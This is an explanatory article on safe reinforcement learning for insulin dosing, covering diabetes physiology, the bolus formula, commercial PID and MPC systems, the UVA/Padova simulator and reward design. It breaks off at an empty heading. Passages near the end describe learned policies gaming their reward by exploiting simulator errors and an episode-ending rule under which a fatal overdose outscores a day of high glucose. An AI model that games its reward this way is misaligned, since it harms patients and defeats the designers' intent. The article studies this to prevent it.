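# Safe reinforcement learning for insulin dosing: exploration limits, high-confidence tests and clinical validation

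## Insulin dosing as a control problem

Insulin dosing means deciding how much insulin a person with diabetes receives, and when. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts its later actions to raise that score. Researchers have combined the two because the right dose varies between people and from day to day in the same person, so a controller that learns might fit a patient better than fixed settings. But learning by trial involves mistakes, and a large enough mistake with insulin can leave a person unconscious or kill them. In this setting, safe reinforcement learning means the methods that keep the controller from driving blood glucose dangerously low, both while it learns and once it is in use.

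### Insulin and diabetes

Glucose is the sugar that blood carries to the body's cells as fuel. Insulin, a hormone made by the beta cells of the pancreas, lowers blood glucose by letting it pass into muscle and fat and by reducing how much the liver and kidneys make. Dénes-Fazakas, Szilágyi and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, attribute type 1 diabetes to an autoimmune reaction that destroys the beta cells, though its exact cause remains unclear. People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin for life. In type 2 diabetes, the pancreas still makes insulin, but it makes too little or the tissues respond weakly to it.

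A healthy pancreas releases less insulin as glucose falls. Someone with type 1 diabetes who has just injected too much cannot reduce the dose, which makes type 1 the more severe control problem. Type 2 is also difficult to control because insulin needs vary from day to day. Boughton and Hovorka (2024), in *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes*, compared this variation across groups and found that it was greatest in adults with type 2 diabetes.

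Treatment imitates the pancreas with two kinds of dose. Basal insulin is the background supply between meals and overnight, and a bolus is a dose for a meal or to correct high glucose. People who inject usually take a long-acting product as basal insulin. Glargine, for example, works for about 24 hours without a pronounced peak, according to the drug table in *A practical approach for implementation of a basal-prandial insulin therapy regimen* (2007). An insulin pump uses only rapid-acting insulin, which it delivers under the skin at a programmed basal rate, with boluses added. Many pump users also wear a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a sensor under the skin that estimates glucose every few minutes. In automated insulin delivery, an algorithm uses the sensor's readings to set some or all of the pump's doses.

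### Two thresholds for low glucose and one for high

The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024), a chapter of its standards of care, puts the desirable glucose range for most adults at 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), or 3.9 to 10.0 millimoles per litre (mmol/L). Glucose below this range is hypoglycaemia, and glucose above it is hyperglycaemia. Hypoglycaemia below 54 mg/dL (3.0 mmol/L) is clinically serious and needs immediate treatment, because the brain starts to run short of fuel at about that level. The Association defines the most serious category by its effects rather than by a glucose level, as an event that alters someone's mental or physical state so much that they need another person's help.

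The same document gives goals for people who wear a CGM. Most adults should spend more than 70% of their time in range. They may spend up to 25% (six hours a day) above 180 mg/dL, but should spend less than 4% (under an hour a day) below 70 mg/dL and less than 1% below 54 mg/dL.

The goals are lopsided because high glucose does its damage over years, while low glucose can injure or kill in a single episode. Cells in the retina, nerves and kidneys take in glucose without needing insulin, so high blood glucose raises the level inside them and disturbs their metabolism. In the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, which randomised people with type 1 diabetes to intensive or standard treatment, tighter control reduced the development and progression of the resulting damage by 50 to 76%. When glucose falls too low, confusion may progress to seizure, coma or death, or the person may fall or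 crash a car. Long-standing diabetes and repeated lows also blunt the early warning signs, such as shaking and sweating, until confusion is the first symptom anyone notices.

Less insulin is not always safer. *Re-starting or initiating guideline-recommended hypoglycemic agents for patients admitted with hyperglycemic crisis* notes that without enough insulin, people with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis, an acute crisis that can be life-threatening without prompt treatment. A controller that withheld insulin to avoid all hypoglycemia would therefore also harm the patient, though more slowly.

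### The bolus calculator

Most people who dose for meals use a formula, either in their heads or in a device:

dose = carbohydrate / CR + (glucose − target) / CF

The carbohydrate ratio (CR) is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. The correction factor (CF) is the fall in glucose, in mg/dL, that one unit produces. A clinician usually chooses both for each patient and revises them from the patient's records.

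Suppose a person with a glucose of 180 mg/dL and a target of 108 mg/dL eats 60 g of carbohydrate. With a CR of 10 g per unit and a CF of 20 mg/dL per unit, the dose is 60/10 = 6 units for the meal plus 72/20 = 3.6 units for the correction, or 9.6 units in total. If the CR is wrongly set to 5, the meal part doubles to 12 units and the total rises to 15.6, because a smaller CR means a larger dose. By the formula, each extra unit lowers glucose by a further 20 mg/dL, so the six extra units would take it 120 mg/dL below the target, to −12 mg/dL. Glucose can't fall below zero, but an overdose this large means the person will soon need sugar.

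The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, a tutorial on choosing CR and CF by reinforcement learning, includes a day of this kind for one simulated patient. With a CR of 5 and a CF of 25, the patient's glucose falls rapidly and without recovery to below 36 mg/dL, at which point the program ends the day. With a CR of 15 and a CF of 22, the same patient completes the day with somewhat high glucose. The tutorial's simulator is only an approximation, so the overall pattern of glucose on those two days is more reliable than the exact values. A physician might well have started with either pair, since both lie within the range that the tutorial treats as a reasonable first guess.

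### Delay, stacking and uncertain meals

Even with perfect settings, the formula operates on a slow and poorly observed system. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that rapid-acting insulin starts to work 10 to 15 minutes after delivery and peaks after one to two hours. Lispro, a common rapid-acting insulin, keeps acting for three to four hours, according to *A Comprehensive Review of the Evolution of Insulin Development*. Nothing can remove insulin once it is under the skin. A pump can stop adding more, and the person can eat sugar or take glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, but a controller that delivers only insulin can push glucose only down.

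Insulin on board is insulin that has been given but has not finished acting. Forgetting it leads to stacking, where corrections given too close together add up to an overdose. Suppose glucose is 208 mg/dL, the target is 108 and the CF is 20. The formula gives a correction of 5 units. An hour later, 1.5 of those units have acted and glucose has fallen to 178. Using the formula again gives another 3.5 units. If the person takes them, the total of 8.5 units will lower glucose by 170 mg/dL, from 208 to 38. The right second dose was zero, because the 3.5 units still on board were enough to bring glucose down to the target. Bolus calculators in pumps therefore subtract an estimate of insulin on board, which depends on another setting, the assumed duration of insulin action.

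The sensor adds its own lag because a CGM measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which trails blood glucose by 5 to 15 minutes according to *Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Metabolic Phenotyping and Precision Nutrition* (2026). If glucose is dropping by 2 mg/dL a minute and the sensor runs ten minutes behind, the display shows 90 mg/dL when blood glucose is already at 70 mg/dL. The sensor also has measurement error. *Expanding the horizon of continuous glucose monitoring* puts the typical error of newer sensors below 10% of the reference value. That is accurate enough for dosing, but near 70 mg/dL a 10% error is 7 mg/dL in either direction.

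Meals are probably the largest unknown. In *Carbohydrate Estimation by a Mobile Phone-Based System Versus Self-Estimations of Individuals*, 19 people with type 1 diabetes estimated the carbohydrate in their food and were off by 28 g on average. Most of the errors were underestimates, which leave glucose high and can lead to the extra corrections that stack. An overestimate is directly harmful. One of 28 g adds 2.8 units at a CR of 10, and at a CF of 20 those units lower glucose to 52 mg/dL instead of the intended 108. Small errors matter much less. *Nutrition education to type 1 diabetes patients* cites one study in which miscounting by 10 g made no significant difference after the meal and another in which 20 g did. In *Modeling Carbohydrate Counting Error in Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Roversi, Vettoretti and colleagues (2020) analysed 692 meals eaten by 50 adults and found larger errors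 for larger meals. Fat and protein can also delay or prolong the rise in glucose, and exercise, illness and stress change the effect of a given dose.

### How commercial systems dose

Engineers have already built controllers that cope with much of this, and a learned controller has to beat them. Two designs dominate.

A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller computes insulin from three quantities: the present gap between glucose and target, the sum of past gaps, and the speed at which glucose is changing. In outline,

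insulin rate = K₁ × gap + K₂ × sum of past gaps + K₃ × rate of change

where the three constants set how strongly the controller reacts to each. The method is simple and engineers can see why it produced a given dose. Its weakness is that it reacts to a rise in glucose that has already begun, with a drug that takes an hour or more to peak. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which in September 2016 became the first approved automated system, used a PID controller with an added term for insulin already delivered. It adjusted basal insulin every five minutes towards a preset target such as 120 mg/dL, as *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* describes.

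Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of how the patient's glucose responds to insulin and food. At each step, the controller predicts glucose under various possible dose sequences, picks the sequence that keeps predicted glucose closest to target, and delivers only the first dose. It then repeats the calculation with the next sensor reading. Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues (2026), in *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, report that commercial systems mostly forecast 30 to 60 minutes ahead and that many add fixed safety rules to the model. This design easily accounts for insulin on board, but its forecasts depend on the model, so performance drops when the patient's actual insulin sensitivity or habits differ from what the model contains.

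Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe a randomised crossover trial in which participants spent 74.4% of the time in range under a personalised MPC controller and 63.7% under PID. Time below 70 mg/dL did not differ significantly, so the gain came from less time above range. Boughton and Hovorka gathered records of results in everyday life from users of each commercial system.

| System | Control method | Users in the data | Time in range | Time below range |
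|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | PID with insulin feedback | over 100,000 | 72.3% | 2.0% |
| Control-IQ | MPC | over 20,000 | 71.5% | 1% |
| DBLG1 | MPC-inspired, self-learning | over 3,500 | 72.1% | 0.9% |
| CamAPS FX | Adaptive MPC | 1,800 | 72.6% | 2.3% |
| Omnipod 5 | MPC | nearly 70,000 | 64.2% | 1.0% |

These figures cannot be used to rank the devices, because the users differ in age and prior glucose control, and Galeano and colleagues found no randomised trial comparing one commercial system with another. The randomised evidence that automated delivery improves on older treatment is solid. They cite a meta-analysis of 12 trials in which it raised time in range by about 11 percentage points with no significant increase in severe hypoglycaemia. A learned controller therefore has to beat roughly 72% of time in range, with 1 or 2% below 70 mg/dL, in everyday use, which is much harder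 than outperforming fixed injections or a plain PID loop in a simulation.

Current systems can still be improved. Nearly all are hybrids that automate insulin between meals but need the user to enter the carbohydrate in each meal. The iLet device does not require carbohydrate entry, but fully automated systems are still in trials. Control-IQ and Omnipod 5 also start from a carbohydrate ratio (CR) and a correction factor (CF) that someone has to set correctly.

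### The same problem in the terms of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the state is everything about the patient that affects future glucose, including insulin on board, food still in the gut and recent exercise. The controller observes only part of the state, mainly through sensor readings and its own record of doses. The action is whatever the controller sets, and a policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. The reward is a number assigned at each time step, and it is higher when glucose is where it should be. An episode is one run of treatment, commonly a day, and the return is the total or average reward over that episode. The learning algorithm searches for a policy with a high expected return.

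How designers define an action affects how much harm a bad one can do. In an early controller from Dénes-Fazakas and colleagues, the action was the pump rate itself, anywhere from 0 to 18 units an hour. In the Seldonian Toolkit tutorial, the controller picks a CR and a CF once a day, and the ordinary bolus formula then computes each dose. If the CR must lie between 5 and 15, the carbohydrate part of the dose for a 60 g meal must be between 4 and 12 units. However, because this controller acts only once a day, it cannot respond to anything that happens later that day.

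The reward needs as much care. One function that Dénes-Fazakas and colleagues tried gives +1 for each reading between 70 and 180 mg/dL, 0 for each reading above 180 and −1 for each reading below 70, then averages over the episode. A day with 72% of readings in range and 4% low has a return of 0.72 − 0.04 = 0.68. A day with 80% in range and 12% low has the same return, 0.80 − 0.12, although the patient has spent nearly three hours hypoglycaemic. Maximising this return therefore does not favour the first day over the second. A heavier penalty for lows increases the time in range needed to offset them, but the trade-off remains, and the size of the penalty does not show how often lows will occur. Much of the work on safety therefore treats hypoglycaemia as a separate quantity with its own limit.

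Delay also makes learning harder. Low glucose at four in the afternoon may result from the lunchtime bolus, a correction dose at two, a walk, or an overestimate of the carbohydrate in lunch. The algorithm has to work out which action led to the bad reward, and it usually needs many days of data to do so.

### Exploration and its dangers

To find out whether a different dose would work better, someone has to try it. Exploration means taking actions that do not look best on present information in order to learn what they do. The simplest scheme, epsilon-greedy, follows the current policy most of the time and picks a random action with a small probability ε. For a pump with rates from 0 to 18 units an hour, 288 decisions a day and ε = 0.05, it would make about 14 random choices a day, each delivering 0.75 units on average. That adds up to nearly 11 units a day at times unrelated to food, more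 than the bolus in the worked example above.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) lists safe exploration among the practical problems that would matter more as learning systems moved from games into the world. A bad move in an Atari game only loses points, but outside a game it can destroy equipment or leave the system in a state from which it cannot recover. The paper points out that common exploration schemes make no attempt to avoid such outcomes. Some choose actions at random. Others assume that an untried action is good until experience shows otherwise, so an insulin controller would most favor doses that no physician has tried. Schemes that follow one unfamiliar plan for a long time could be even worse, because a single random pulse of insulin may have no noticeable effect, but the effect of a slightly excessive rate accumulates overnight.

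Amodei and colleagues also consider a hard-coded override, such as a rule that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it comes too near the ground. They accept that this works when the designers know every likely failure in advance. Insulin dosing only partly fits this case. Its main failure, glucose below 54 mg/dL, is well known and easy to state, but a pump has no manoeuvre equivalent to the helicopter's climb. If a rule stops the pump at 70 mg/dL, insulin from the previous three hours is still at work, so any useful override has to act on a forecast.

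Safe exploration means trying unfamiliar actions in order to learn while keeping the chance of serious harm below a stated limit. For insulin, the limit might be a maximum probability of glucose falling below 54 mg/dL, or a maximum difference from a dose the patient already tolerates. Having a clinician approve every experiment would also satisfy the definition, but it is impractical at 288 decisions a day.

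Developers can build such limits in at several points. They can train the controller on simulated patients and penalise or cap the hypoglycaemia it causes. Before anyone uses a new policy, they can test it statistically against data from an old one and keep the old one if the evidence is too weak. Amodei and colleagues thought that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures everything. When a controller tries new doses on a patient, a protocol can keep each step close to treatment known to be tolerable. While the pump is running, a separate check every few minutes can reduce or block a proposed dose before the pump delivers it.

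## Virtual patients: what the simulators compute and what they leave out

A reinforcement-learning program may need thousands of days of treatment before its policy works well, and simulation can supply them quickly. *Diabetes Technology*, a review of the engineering, reports that simulating 24 hours of automated insulin delivery takes under two seconds, so 10,000 days (27 years for one patient) take less than six hours of computing. Nearly all results on learned insulin dosing come from simulation, and many come from one family of models that researchers at the University of Virginia (UVA) and the University of Padova developed together.

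A virtual patient is a set of numbers, such as body weight, stomach-emptying speed and insulin sensitivity, that goes into a fixed set of equations. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the first version of the UVA/Padova simulator, whose equations have 26 free parameters.

### From a meal and a dose to a glucose reading

The simulator divides the body into compartments, each holding an amount of glucose or insulin, and computes the flow between them minute by minute. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, give the full equations. Carbohydrate passes through three compartments: solid food in the stomach, liquid in the stomach, and the gut. If D₂ is the glucose in the liquid part of the stomach and D₃ the glucose in the gut, both in milligrams, then

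dD₃/dt = e × D₂ − a × D₃

The left side is the rate at which the amount of glucose in the gut changes. The first term on the right is glucose arriving from the stomach, and the second is glucose passing into the blood. The absorption rate a is constant for each patient, but the emptying rate e depends on how full the stomach is, so doubling a meal does not simply double the glucose entering the blood at each moment. Ra, the rate at which the meal adds glucose to plasma, is the second term reduced slightly for carbohydrate that never reaches the blood, then divided by body weight.

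Insulin from the pump starts in one compartment under the skin. Some passes directly into plasma and the rest moves through a second compartment first:

dS₁/dt = u − (c + a₁) × S₁

dS₂/dt = c × S₁ − a₂ × S₂

Here u is the pump's delivery rate, S₁ and S₂ are the amounts of insulin in the two compartments, c is the rate of transfer between them, and a₁ and a₂ are the rates at which each empties into plasma. If the pump stops, u becomes zero, but insulin keeps entering plasma until S₁ and S₂ are empty. Because of this insulin on board, shutting off the pump when glucose reaches 70 mg/dL is too late.

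Plasma insulin then acts, after a delay, on production in the liver and on uptake in muscle and fat. Two more equations keep the accounts, with Gp for glucose in plasma and Gt for glucose in the tissues:

dGp/dt = EGP + Ra − Uii − E − k₁Gp + k₂Gt

dGt/dt = k₁Gp − k₂Gt − Uid

EGP is the liver's glucose production. Uii is insulin-independent uptake, mainly by the brain, and Uid is insulin-dependent uptake. E is the glucose lost in urine, which is zero until plasma glucose passes a threshold. The terms with k₁ and k₂ represent exchange between plasma and tissue. Suppose the liver supplies 2 mg of glucose per kilogram of body weight per minute and lunch supplies 6, while the brain takes up 1 and a net 5 moves into the tissues. Plasma then gains 2 mg/kg each minute. If that glucose spreads through 1.8 decilitres of fluid per kilogram, its concentration rises by about 1.1 mg/dL per minute.

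The controller receives this concentration only through a simulated sensor, which adds the lag between blood and the fluid under the skin, a calibration error and random noise. Kovatchev and colleagues stress that real sensor errors persist from one reading to the next, and that the usual shortcut of adding independent noise gives unrealistic results. If errors were independent, averaging nine readings would cut a typical error of 10 mg/dL to about 3, and a policy could learn to rely on the average. Averaging does not remove a calibration error, however, because it affects every reading. Kovatchev and colleagues compared their simulated errors with those of 56 real sensors worn by 28 people, and found that 67% of the simulated readings and 69% of the real ones were within 10 mg/dL. This comparison supports the size of the simulated errors but did not test how long they last. A simulated pump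 then delivers insulin in discrete steps, as real pumps do.

### Drawing a population

The developers drew each virtual patient's 26 parameter values from a joint distribution, so that parameters that vary together in people also vary together in the simulator. Values picked independently would seldom describe a possible person. In 2008 the developers had reliable distributions only for adults without diabetes. According to Dalla Man and colleagues, they kept the spread and correlations from that group and shifted the averages. They raised the liver's glucose production for type 1 diabetes, then raised insulin sensitivity for children and lowered it for adolescents. From these distributions they randomly drew 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children.

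The variation among virtual children therefore comes from healthy adults. The developers checked the population against real patients' correction factors, glucose traces from children in a clinical trial, and episodes of moderate hypoglycaemia induced in adults at Virginia. For the next version, they also discarded implausible virtual patients, including any whose glucose would settle at 300 mg/dL or below without insulin. They then removed those with the most unusual combinations of parameters, roughly one in twenty. These exclusions make the population more believable, but may remove some of the patients on whom a dosing policy is most likely to fail.

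The average carbohydrate ratio (CR) of the virtual adults shows how much the population depends on such choices. It rose from 10.5 g per unit in the first version to 15.9 in the second, partly because the developers changed the rule for calculating it. At those averages, the bolus for a 60 g meal fell from 5.7 units to 3.8.

### Three versions

The 2008 version underestimated hypoglycaemia, the main safety concern. Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) report in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* that later trials of automated delivery recorded it much more often than the simulator had suggested.

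The second version, which the developers submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in April 2013 and published in 2014, changed the equations for low glucose. Insulin's effect on glucose uptake now grows as glucose falls below the patient's usual fasting level, until glucose reaches 60 mg/dL. The developers also added the body's own release of glucagon, which weakens the longer a patient has had diabetes. To test the new uptake rule, they used data from an experiment in which researchers lowered the glucose of 32 people with type 1 diabetes to 50 mg/dL under supervision. They fitted a simplified model to the readings above 60 mg/dL and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were too low, which the developers expected because the simplified model left out the body's defences against hypoglycaemia. But the experiment did not directly measure the liver's glucose output, so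 it could not confirm that those defences accounted for the whole gap.

Both versions kept each patient's parameters constant through the day. *Circadian Variability of Insulin Sensitivity* (Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues, 2015) describes earlier measurements in which people with type 1 diabetes were less sensitive to insulin at breakfast than at lunch or dinner, although the group was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. The third version lets sensitivity vary over the day and includes the rise in glucose that many people have late in the night. These changes extended the model's intended use from one meal to one day (Visentin, Campos-Náñez and colleagues, 2018, *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*).

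That extension is important because a typical reinforcement-learning episode is a day with several meals. Dalla Man and colleagues state that the FDA accepted the 2008 and 2013 versions only for single-meal scenarios. They add that users could simulate several meals, but "the results would not be realistic" without parameters that change over time. In many studies, learning algorithms are nevertheless trained for simulated days or weeks on copies of the 2008 version.

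### What the FDA accepted in 2008

In January 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in testing control algorithms for automated insulin delivery before human studies. In April 2008 it granted an investigational device exemption, which permits testing an unapproved device on human volunteers, for a trial of one such algorithm. According to Kovatchev and colleagues, who built the simulator and applied for the exemption, all the safety evidence in the application came from simulation.

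Kovatchev and colleagues described simulation as a prerequisite for clinical trials, not a substitute for them, and warned that good simulated performance does not guarantee good performance in the body. They also considered it "premature" to call the simulator FDA-approved. The agency had accepted it for certain preclinical experiments, which is also different from approving a device for sale.

It was reasonable to accept the simulator for that purpose because its 300 virtual patients vary more than a handful of animals, and researchers can subject them to failures that would be unethical to try on a person. In one test, the developers simulated a pump stuck at its maximum rate until it had emptied its 300-unit reservoir. Starting from a glucose level of 110 mg/dL, a virtual patient with very high insulin sensitivity reached 70 mg/dL after 37.5 minutes, while one with low sensitivity took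 more than two hours. Such a test can eliminate a bad alarm or controller before anyone wears it, but passing does not show that a controller is safe, because a person may differ from every virtual patient.

Later papers often describe the FDA's acceptance of the simulator as approval and extend it to software that the FDA never considered. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) calls the UVA/Padova model an "FDA-approved clinical diabetes simulator" with 300 virtual patients, then runs its experiments on a customised implementation with 30. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* cites the supposed approval as grounds for the simulator's "extremely high clinical relevance and reliability", although its experiments ran on an open-source copy. A reader of either paper could easily conclude, wrongly, that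 a regulator had endorsed the software it tested on.

### The licensed simulator and simglucose

The Epsilon Group sells licenses for the UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Metabolic Simulator. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* describes version 3.2, which runs in the commercial package MATLAB/Simulink and by default contains 30 virtual patients: ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. This version still does not simulate daily changes in insulin sensitivity, according to *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies*.

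Machine-learning researchers mostly use simglucose, a free Python program that approximates the 2008 version and also has 30 virtual patients. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* used an open-source Python copy because the licensed program requires every algorithm to sit inside a Simulink block, while most learning software runs in Python. Some papers treat simglucose and the UVA/Padova simulator as the same program, including *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025). *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) distinguishes them, listing as a limitation that simglucose is not the version the FDA accepted.

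The developers of the Seldonian Toolkit found a more serious problem while preparing their tutorial on bolus settings. In many of the 30 patients, glucose reached values they considered unphysical within a few hours, with every reasonable pair of CR and correction factor (CF) they tried. No algorithm can improve such a patient's settings, because every choice fails. They therefore ran their experiment on a single adult whose glucose was less volatile.

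Some of the trouble may come from the test rather than from simglucose. The tutorial treats anything below 36 or above 350 mg/dL as unphysical, but real people with untreated type 1 diabetes can exceed 350. The developers had also replaced the program's basal-only controller with one that gives only boluses. If that left the virtual patients without background insulin, their glucose would be expected to rise very high. Even so, a result from the one patient who behaved well is weak evidence about the others.

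Testing on all ten adults does not help much either. Suppose they were a random sample of real adults and a controller harmed none of them. We could conclude with 95% confidence only that it would harm fewer than about 26% of adults, because at a true rate of 26%, a sample of ten has about a 5% chance of containing no one harmed. Simulating more days per patient does not change this figure. Testing on new virtual patients does expose failures. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) found that policies that met their safety limits on the training patients often broke them on unseen ones.

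### What the equations omit

The equations for glucose have no term for exercise, illness, stress or the menstrual cycle. Researchers have built extensions for some of these. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* uses a simulator from Oregon Health & Science University that includes physical activity and bases its 99 virtual patients on data from 20 real ones. Kwon and colleagues added exercise driven by heart rate, daily variation in metabolism, and patients who do not always follow the recommended dose. These additions make the test harder and probably more realistic, but acceptance of the original model does not cover them.

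The basic simulator also simplifies meals. The controller can receive the exact carbohydrate content, so researchers often add errors by hand. *Long-Term Glucose Forecasting Using a Physiological Model and Deconvolution* let the user's estimate fall anywhere from 30% below the true amount to 20% above it, which gives an average error of about 8 g for a meal with 60 g of carbohydrate. The 19 people in the carbohydrate-estimation study described earlier were off by 28 g on average, though their meals may have been larger. The Type 1 Diabetes Patient Decision Simulator is more complete because it adds a model of the patient's behaviour to the UVA/Padova equations. Camerlingo, Vettoretti and Sparacino (2020), in *Mathematical Models of Meal Amount and Timing Variability*, extended it with realistic variation in when and how much people eat.

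The standard simulated pump delivers every dose the controller orders, but on a real patient the thin tube under the skin can bend or come loose. Glucose then rises and the controller orders more insulin, which never reaches the patient. The controller still counts these doses as insulin on board, so it may withhold insulin after the patient has replaced the tube. Training with a pump that never fails gives a policy no examples from which to learn the signs of a blockage.

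### How a policy can exploit the errors

A reinforcement-learning algorithm searches for behaviour that produces a high return in the simulator, even if it does so only because the simulator is wrong. Under the reward discussed earlier, which gives +1 for each reading in range, holding glucose at 75 overnight scores as well as holding it at 110, and it lets glucose rise further after breakfast before leaving the range. In a model whose insulin sensitivity never changes, the pump rate that holds 75 tonight will hold it every night, so the policy is not penalised for keeping glucose near the lower limit. In a person who went running that afternoon, the same rate could cause serious hypoglycaemia. The 2008 equations increase the danger because they underestimate how often glucose goes low.

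A policy can also exploit the rule for ending an episode. In the Seldonian Toolkit tutorial, every reward is zero or negative, and there is a reading every three minutes, or 480 a day. A reading of 250 mg/dL gives a reward of about −3.2, so a whole day at that level totals about −1,550. The worst reward, at 36 mg/dL, is about −29. If the program simply added up rewards and stopped when glucose fell below 36, a policy that got there within the first hour would receive at most 20 rewards, for a total no worse than −580. A massive overdose would then score better than a day of high glucose.

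The tutorial closes this loophole by giving the minimum reward to every reading remaining that day after an early stop, so a crash in the first hour gives a total reward of nearly −14,000. A researcher who notices this kind of error can fix it, but errors in physiology are harder to notice because the simulated glucose traces still look plausible.

### Models fitted to one person

One response is to replace the average virtual patient with a model of the person who will receive the insulin. ReplayBG, a tool from the University of Padova, estimates a person's parameters from their own glucose, insulin and meal records, then reruns the same days with different doses. The replay method from the University of Virginia also retains what the fitted model cannot explain. At each reading, the program works out the gap between recorded and modelled glucose, treats it as the effect of unknown events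 such as a walk or an unlogged snack, and puts that effect back when it reruns the day. In the simplest, linear case:

replayed glucose = recorded glucose + (model with new doses − model with recorded doses)

If the doses are unchanged, the bracket is zero and the replay matches the record exactly. The more the doses differ from the recorded ones, the more the replay depends on the model.

Suppose a person took 6 units at lunch, their glucose fell to a low of 95 mg/dL, and each extra unit lowers that value by 20. The replay gives a believable 75 for a dose of 7 units, but 15 for 10 units. Long before that, a real body would have released glucose and a conscious person would have eaten something. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* used replay to compare two implementations of the same dosing program, and acknowledges that its linear assumption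 fails if their doses diverge widely. That limit is tolerable when two programs are supposed to give nearly the same dose, but it is more serious for a learned policy, whose purpose is to dose differently.

The unexplained part of the record also biases the replay, because some of it is the person's response to the old dose. Suppose they ate an unlogged biscuit at four o'clock because their glucose was dropping. The replay repeats the biscuit's effect under a smaller dose that would have made the biscuit unnecessary, so the smaller dose looks worse than it is.

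Even a perfect fit to a patient's records may leave insulin's effect unknown. For example, a patient might always take 6 units with 60 g of carbohydrate and always return to 140 mg/dL. In one model, each gram raises glucose by 2 mg/dL and each unit lowers it by 20. In another, the figures are 4 and 40. Both fit every recorded day because the effects of the meal and the dose cancel out. For a dose of 8 units with the same meal, however, the first predicts 100 mg/dL and the second predicts 60. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* addresses this problem in neural networks fitted to individual patients, and tests both their forecasting accuracy and whether they respond plausibly to changes in insulin and carbohydrate. The best remedy is data in which the dose varied for reasons unrelated to the meal, but collecting such data requires patients to take those doses.

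### The 2025 digital-twin trial

A digital twin is a model of one person that developers keep up to date with new data. A team led by Boris Kovatchev built twins into a system, Adaptive Biobehavioral Control, and tested it for six months in a randomised trial of people with type 1 diabetes who used automated insulin delivery. The system used each person's data to re-optimise their insulin controller's settings every two weeks. Users could also replay their days on the twin with different basal or bolus settings, such as another overnight rate, and see the result before changing the real device.

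The University of Virginia's *Interactive Artificial Pancreas Better Controls Type 1 Diabetes Using Digital Twins* (2025) reports that time in range rose from 72% to 77% among people using the system, or about 72 minutes a day. Their HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over roughly three months, fell from 6.8% to 6.6%. The researchers designed the system to address a common plateau, in which most users of automated insulin delivery improve at first and then stay between 70% and 75% time in range.

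The gain is worthwhile for people who were already well controlled, but it came from automatic tuning and the user's own experiments together, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the twin's "what if" answers. The university's account also includes no comparison-group result and no figure for time below 70 mg/dL. The trial did not involve a policy learned by reinforcement learning. Users adjusted the settings of a controller they already wore, which probably kept the new doses close enough to the recorded ones for a replay to be informative.

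## Training a controller under a limit on hypoglycaemia

Developers who train a controller on virtual patients can penalise low glucose in the reward, or they can count it separately and cap it. Most work on insulin has used a penalty, and the weaknesses of that approach explain the interest in a cap.

### A risk score for glucose

The reward in the earlier example gives −1 to every reading below 70 mg/dL, so it treats 69 and 30 as equally bad. A graded score avoids this. Boris Kovatchev and three co-authors published one in 1997, and Kwon and colleagues still use it to compare controllers:

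f(G) = 1.509 × ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)

r(G) = 10 × f(G)²

G is glucose in mg/dL and ln is the natural logarithm, which stretches the low end of the scale, where a few mg/dL matter, and compresses the high end. The function f is zero near 112 mg/dL, negative below that and positive above it, so squaring it makes the risk rise as glucose moves in either direction. At 54 mg/dL, for example, ln G is 3.989, which becomes 4.481 when raised to the power 1.084. Subtracting 5.381 gives −0.900, multiplying by 1.509 gives −1.359, and ten times the square of that gives a risk of 18.5.

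| Glucose (mg/dL) | f | Risk r |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | −1.91 | 36.4 |
| 54 | −1.36 | 18.5 |
| 70 | −0.88 | 7.8 |
| 112 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 180 | 0.88 | 7.7 |
| 250 | 1.50 | 22.4 |

On the blood glucose risk score r, a fall of 16 mg/dL from 70 to 54 adds as much risk as a rise of about 52 mg/dL from 180 to 232. A designer can set the controller's reward to −r, which penalises deep lows far more heavily than shallow ones.

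That still doesn't stop a policy from reducing high glucose by causing more low glucose. The risk at 50 mg/dL is 22.5, almost the same as at 250. Suppose that under one policy a patient spends 80% of the day near 112 mg/dL and 20% at 250. The average risk is 0.20 × 22.4 = 4.5, and glucose is never low. A second policy gives more insulin, so the patient spends 85% of the day near 112, 10% at 250 and 5% at 50. The average risk falls to 0.10 × 22.4 + 0.05 × 22.5 = 3.4, and time in range rises. An algorithm that maximises average reward will therefore select the second policy, even though the patient now spends 72 minutes a day at a level that needs immediate treatment.

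### When the reward measures the wrong thing

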